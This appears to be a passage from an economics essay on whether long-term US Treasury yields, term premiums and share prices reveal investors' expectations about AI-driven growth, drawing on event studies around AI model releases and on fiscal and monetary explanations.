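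Yields also began to fall before the models came out. In Björkegren's results for closed models, the 30-year yield had fallen 0.09 points by five trading days before release and 0.122 points by the day before, out of a total fall of 0.176 points. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before release.

Leaks could explain some of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But traders on the prediction market Polymarket began to expect GPT-5 in the right week only four days before it was released. A few outside testers may have known more, but their knowledge is unlikely to have moved the whole Treasury market two or three weeks early. Labs might instead have chosen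 to release models when markets were moving in a particular direction, though neither study shows that they did.

### Share prices barely responded

AI shares should react if investors are learning about AI. Andrews and Farboodi applied the same method to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, whose chips several leading labs use. Apart from brief periods early in the windows, both moved much as they did around random dates, whether the news about AI progress was good or bad. Trading volume in Treasury bonds was also normal.

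Good news about AI can raise both expected profits, which pushes share prices up, and the return that investors demand, which pushes them down, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Nvidia's share price is also so volatile that a moderate response would be hard to detect. If it typically moved by 20% over a 61-day window for other reasons, the average of 30 non-overlapping windows would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and any overlap would widen it.

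Björkegren also looked at the shares of large technology companies. In 2023 and 2024 they did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a conclusion, and some of the differences disappeared or changed sign when he added releases from 2025. A clear response in shares would have been the most natural confirmation that news about AI caused the moves in bond yields, but the weak response doesn't refute the findings about bonds.

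### Consequences for the argument and the objection

In the event studies of the closed models nearest the frontier, bond yields fell when forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, the opposite of what the theory of Chow and colleagues predicts. If that effect is real, yields could stay ordinary or even decline as investors became more confident of AGI, so an ordinary yield would no longer be a sign of doubt.

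The finding is less damaging to the claim that near-certainty about a boom would raise yields, because a small increase in the probability of AI can have the opposite effect from certainty. In the earlier example where workers can only lend, a 10% chance of AI lowered the real rate, but certainty raised it. No release between 2022 and 2025 can have made investors certain of 30% annual growth, so the event studies provide no evidence of how yields would respond if they were. Halperin's argument in the Mercatus Center interview is about that case.

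The event studies also call for some revision to the objection from history. They don't measure how closely real rates follow expected growth, because nobody recorded investors' growth forecasts before and after each release. They do suggest that long-term yields respond to something in the news about AI, which counts against the idea that bond investors ignore AI. But the direction of the response makes yields harder to interpret than a weak positive link would. With a weak positive link, a large enough rise in yields would still be a sign of higher expected growth, but if good news about AI can also lower yields, a fall could mean that investors have become either more or less confident in AI.

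## Which yield movements would reveal changed expectations about AI

Expected growth, central bank policy and public debt can all move a bond yield, but they affect different parts of it, so economists can learn more by separating those parts.

### The parts of a long yield

The yield on an ordinary Treasury bond is roughly:

expected real short rate + expected inflation + term premium + default compensation − convenience yield

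The real short rate is the return on very short loans after inflation. The first two terms are averages over the bond's life. The convenience yield is the return investors give up to hold a bond they can easily sell or use as collateral.

Suppose investors expect real short rates to average 1.8% and inflation to average 2.3% over the life of a bond. They also want a term premium of 1.0% and another 0.2% for default risk, but accept 0.2% less because the bond is convenient to hold. The bond then yields 5.1%. It would also yield 5.1% if they expected real short rates of 2.8% and wanted no term premium. Only the second case might reflect faster expected growth.

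### How economists estimate each part

Inflation compensation is the easiest part of a yield to measure. It is the gap between the yields on an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity. According to the German market report *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), the ordinary 10-year yield was 5.09% on 3 December 2026, up 0.02 percentage points in a day. The 10-year TIPS yield was 2.91% on 2 December, so inflation compensation was about 2.2 percentage points. This includes extra yield for the risk that inflation will be higher than expected, and it is a little too low if investors also want extra yield on TIPS because they are harder to sell.

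Credit default swap prices give an estimate of default compensation. To measure the convenience yield, economists combine a TIPS with an inflation swap, a contract that exchanges inflation-linked payments for fixed ones. This combination pays the same as an ordinary Treasury bond, so any difference in yield reflects convenience. NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, which summarises research by Viral Acharya and Toomas Laarits, reports a convenience yield of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in normal times.

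The term premium is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the short rates that investors expect. Economists use term structure models, which assume that a few common factors drive all bond yields. They estimate how those factors have behaved in the past, use them to forecast short rates, and treat most of the rest of the yield as term premium.

Christensen and Rudebusch compare four such models' estimates of the neutral rate, measured as the real short rate expected five to ten years ahead.

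| Model | Data | Adjusts for liquidity? | Rise from 2020–21 low to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | Ordinary bonds and TIPS | No | 0.96 points |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | Ordinary bonds, TIPS, inflation and surveys | Yes | 1.47 points |
| Christensen and Rudebusch, basic | TIPS only | No | 1.23 points |
| Christensen and Rudebusch, extended | TIPS only | Yes | 1.00 point |

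The neutral rate rose in all the models, but their estimates of its level differ by about one percentage point. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds about the same amount to the 30-year rate.

Surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on bond prices. Economists take professional forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate five to ten years ahead and subtract forecast inflation. This measure also rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025.

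The models may also miss expectations of an AI boom, because they are estimated from decades in which short rates never approached 30% and usually returned towards a slowly changing average. If investors began to expect a boom in the 2040s, a model would probably attribute much of the rise in distant forward rates to a higher term premium rather than to higher expected short rates. A low estimate of expected short rates is therefore weak evidence that investors don't expect a boom.

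### Why long yields have risen

Christensen and Rudebusch report average daily changes in yields from January 2020 to September 2025, and separate averages for three-day windows around 52 pieces of fiscal news, 26 AI release dates and the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Multiplying these averages by the number of days gives a rough split of the rise in the ordinary 10-year yield, in percentage points:

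| Part of the yield | Whole period | Fiscal news | AI releases | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation compensation | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Real rates for years 1–5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Expected real short rates for years 6–10 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Term and liquidity premiums for years 6–10 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | +2.3 | +0.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

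The last two parts use the average of the four models. Years 6 to 10 make up half of a 10-year bond's life, so a 2-point rise in the rates for those years adds only 1 point to the yield.

Monetary tightening should mainly affect real rates for the first five years, which account for about 0.6 points of the rise. The real forward rate for years 6 to 10 rose by about two points, but the model estimates of the expected short rate for those years rose by only 0.6 points. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the rise in the forward rate came from premiums, which the Ramsey rule does not link to growth.

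The negative figures for Fed meetings do not show that tight money lowered yields. Investors often learn what the Fed will do from inflation reports and speeches, so most of the effect on yields can come before a meeting. Almost all of the long-term decline in yields before 2020 happened around these meetings, but the later rise happened on other days.

Public debt explains a modest share of the rise in yields. Over the period, the Congressional Budget Office raised its projection of federal debt ten years ahead by about 20% of GDP. Yields rose around the fiscal news, but the average daily increase was not statistically significant. Christensen and Rudebusch think their estimate probably overstates the total effect because it covers a broad set of fiscal events. But they cite earlier research by Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig that attributes about half a percentage point of the rise in 10-year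 TIPS yields between February 2020 and October 2023 to fiscal news, about twice Christensen and Rudebusch's estimate.

The rise in the ordinary 10-year yield since the end of 2022 has come entirely from the real yield, with no contribution from expected inflation. At the end of 2022, the ordinary yield was about 3.9% and the real yield 1.6%, so inflation compensation was 2.3%, slightly more than in December 2026. The increase in the real yield could reflect tight money, higher premiums or higher expected growth.

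*US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, summarises the view of Seema Shah, chief strategist at Principal Asset Management. She thinks monetary policy started the bond sell-off, but that the term premium became the cause during 2026. Her reason is that yields kept rising when economic data weakened. She blames budget deficits, heavy bond issuance, geopolitical uncertainty and competition for capital from AI investment.

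The yields give her only limited support. The 10-year yield rose by about 0.8 points between the start of 2026 and 23 November, according to a second report titled *US-Anleihen* (2026). The 30-year yield started the year at 4.83%, judging by Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026), and rose by only about 0.5 points. A higher term premium would normally raise the longest yields most, so the smaller rise at 30 years fits monetary tightening better, though premiums may have mattered more in particular months.

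As Halperin suggested, AI companies' borrowing could be raising yields too. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) quotes fund managers who think corporate bonds are competing with long Treasuries for buyers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that this effect is strongest when investors see the two kinds of bond as close substitutes. Since the autumn of 2025, many AI companies have paid a larger premium over Treasuries, which suggests their bonds have become poorer substitutes.

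### Could faster growth make Treasury bonds safer?

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in a 2026 post on The Two Cents that good news about AI could lower Treasury yields. They argue that faster growth would improve public finances, because tax revenue grows with the economy while much public spending doesn't. For example, pensions already in payment rise with prices, and health spending depends mainly on how many people are old. By the CBO's rules of thumb, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years reduces revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion, and faster growth has the opposite effects.

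The government can ultimately repay its debt only from primary surpluses, meaning taxes minus all spending except interest. Kung and co-authors estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the present value of those surpluses, and therefore the value of the debt, by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Their estimate allows real interest rates to rise with growth, which makes distant surpluses less valuable. They calculate that ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points as a result.

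Elsewhere the same post gives the fall as 1.01 points. A 4% price rise would produce a fall of that size if the average duration of the debt were about four years, and the smaller figure if it were about six. The post also gives both 1.07% and 1.53% as the amount revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%. The estimate depends even more on the distant future. Expected surpluses over the next 30 years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, so the debt's whole market value depends on what the government does after 2055. Kung and co-authors set the value of those later surpluses so that the total matches the debt's market price.

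Their explanation is attractive partly because it requires investors to revise their growth forecasts only slightly. Around 17 AI releases, the 10-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points over 15 days. If each extra 0.1 points of expected annual growth lowers the yield by 0.7 points, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by little more than 0.01 points per release. The CBO's baseline already includes an extra 0.1 points of annual growth from AI, according to the German development bank KfW (2026).

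Bond investors also appear to care about public finances. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) argues that the premium investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has shrunk, and that Treasury prices fall on bad fiscal news. If so, good fiscal news should raise them. However, Lustig is one of the three economists who proposed the AI explanation, so this is not independent support.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the explanation using the price of insurance against an American default within five years. If AI news made Treasuries safer, this insurance should have become cheaper around releases. Its price mostly moved as it did around random dates, although there were some significant changes early in the windows around good news. Five-year Treasury yields did fall, so the insurance's short maturity doesn't explain why its price mostly showed no unusual movement.

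A second test used the extra yield on corporate bonds over government bonds. If good news made the government safer but helped companies less, that gap should widen. Instead, it narrowed slightly around good news, though the change was not statistically significant, and widened around bad news. This test is less clear than the first because AI may also have changed the risk of corporate default.

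Default insurance is an incomplete test because it pays only if the government defaults. A government that borrows in its own currency can instead let inflation reduce the value of its debt. Kung and co-authors divide their predicted fall of 1.01 points into 0.39 from lower expected inflation, 0.44 from a lower term premium and 0.17 from a higher convenience yield. None of these changes would necessarily lower the price of default insurance.

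Inflation compensation is a better test of that prediction. The fiscal explanation attributes about two-fifths of the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, but inflation compensation hardly changed in Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows. Andrews and Farboodi used longer windows and found that it fell at long maturities, so the result depends on how quickly investors respond.

The term premium gives the explanation more support. PIMCO estimates that lower term premiums account for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. PIMCO used a Federal Reserve staff model closely related to the one by D'Amico, Kim and Wei, and gives no margin of error for this estimate.

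Christensen and Rudebusch's figures are consistent with this. Around AI releases, the real forward rate for years 6 to 10 fell a total of 0.63 percentage points, while the real short rates expected for those years fell 0.28 points on average across the four models. Premiums therefore explain a little over half of the fall in the forward rate. The two estimates cover many of the same releases and use similar models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

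It is hard to explain a fall in expected real short rates by better public finances. Kung and co-authors assume that faster growth raises real rates, so their explanation can cover only the part of the fall in yields that comes from premiums. The fall in expected rates needs another cause, such as precautionary saving. Only one of the four models shows a fall significant at the 5% level, so it might also be partly due to chance.

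Better public finances could lower yields enough to hide a modest rise in expected growth, but not near-certainty about a boom of 30% a year. If real rates eventually rise one-for-one with growth, 28 extra points of growth would add about 28 points to real rates, far more than all the premiums and expected inflation in today's yields combined.

### What officials and economists expect AI to do to the neutral rate

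Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the neutral rate, and has slightly raised his long-term estimate of it because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to be "structurally disinflationary". He and former governor Stephen Miran think it will expand the economy's capacity so much that the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation.

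Their disagreement is mainly about timing. If people start to spend their expected wealth before AI has increased production, demand exceeds supply and the central bank has to raise real rates. If production grows first, or if workers save because they fear for their jobs, the bank can lower real rates. Warsh's argument therefore concerns the years when supply outpaces demand, and does not contradict the Ramsey rule's prediction for an economy where people expect fast growth to continue.

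Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) say in *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, that AI may alter the neutral rate, but they do not say in which direction or by how much. In the standard models they discuss, AI tends to raise inflation because households spend more when they expect higher incomes. This effect is smaller, and may reverse, if productivity grows faster than people expected or if households fear losing work. The median estimate they report is that AI will add about 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

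In *What next for r∗?*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Lukasz Rachel (2025) estimates that AI could raise the neutral rate by perhaps one percentage point over five years. Without such changes, he expects ageing and slow productivity growth to lower it by half a point by 2050.

Rachel estimates that the neutral rate would also rise by about one point if recent losses on government bonds convinced investors that these bonds are not safe. Extra borrowing to pay for Social Security and a retreat from globalisation could each add about half a point. A one-point rise in real yields is therefore about what he would expect from either AI or a loss of confidence in government bonds.

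Christensen and Rudebusch conclude that neither fiscal news nor AI news explains most of the recent rise in the neutral rate. They acknowledge that investors may learn about both gradually, through company results or the spread of AI in everyday work, rather than on the dates chosen for the study. AI could therefore be slowly raising the neutral rate in a way that event studies would miss.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

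The table shows how each change in beliefs or policy should affect market prices if nothing else changes. A distant real forward rate is one for a period starting at least ten years from now.

| Change | Distant real forward rates | Inflation compensation | Term premium | Default insurance | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expected growth, widely shared | Rise, most after the expected start of the boom | Unclear | Falls if the boom is uncertain | Cheaper | AI shares rise relative to others; overall effect depends on θ |
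| Higher extinction risk | Rise, equally at all maturities if the annual risk is constant | No change | Little change | Little change | Fall |
| Gains concentrated among owners of capital | Flat or falling | Unclear | Probably falls | Little change | AI shares rise relative to others; equity premium rises |
| Better public finances | Fall slightly | Falls | Falls | Cheaper, if default was a concern | Little direct effect |
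| Monetary tightening | Little change; near rates rise | Falls | Unclear | Little change | Fall |
| Higher term premium | Rise | Rises if investors fear inflation | Rises | Dearer if public debt is the cause | Fall |

The term premium falls in the first row because a long bond protects investors if the boom doesn't arrive. In the earlier example with even odds of a boom, real short rates average 7.7% across the two outcomes, but the 30-year bond yields only 5.1%. Investors who repeatedly made short loans would earn more on average, but the extra return would come in the boom, when an extra dollar is worth least to them. They therefore accept a lower yield on the long bond, which makes its term premium about −2.6 percentage points.

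The clearest sign that investors expected AI to cause an economic boom or human extinction would be a rise of several percentage points in distant real forward rates, with little change in inflation compensation or the cost of default insurance. Tight monetary policy would mainly raise near-term rates, and fear of excessive public debt should raise inflation compensation or the cost of default insurance. The rise would have to be large to distinguish it from a change in the premium on distant real rates, which appears to have grown by about 1.4 percentage points between January 2020 and September 2025.

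Surveys of forecasters could help show whether such a rise reflected changed expectations or a higher term premium. If forecasters also expected much higher real short rates in the 2040s, expected growth would be the more likely cause. If their forecasts stayed the same while forward rates rose, investors would probably be demanding a larger premium, unless bond traders had changed their expectations and forecasters hadn't.

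Share prices would then help show whether investors expected a boom or extinction. A sharp jump in forward rates at one maturity and a rise in AI shares relative to others would suggest that they expected a boom. If forward rates rose by similar amounts at every maturity and all shares fell, extinction would fit better.

A boom that comes in rare leaps, as in Wachter and Wachter's model, would be harder to recognise. Bond prices would barely change, and the equity premium would rise, much as it would if gains were concentrated. Timing may help to identify concentrated gains of the kind Caballero describes, since real rates rise while companies are installing new capital and fall afterwards. Near forward rates should therefore rise relative to distant ones, unlike in a lasting boom that begins later.

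When good news about AI lowers Treasury yields, comparing them with other countries' yields can help explain why. Better American public finances should lower Treasury yields relative to those on British or German inflation-linked bonds. Precautionary saving by people who fear for their jobs should lower real yields in all these countries, because capital moves between them. Within the United States, economists could also compare Treasuries with interest-rate swaps, private contracts whose rates depend less directly on the government's finances.
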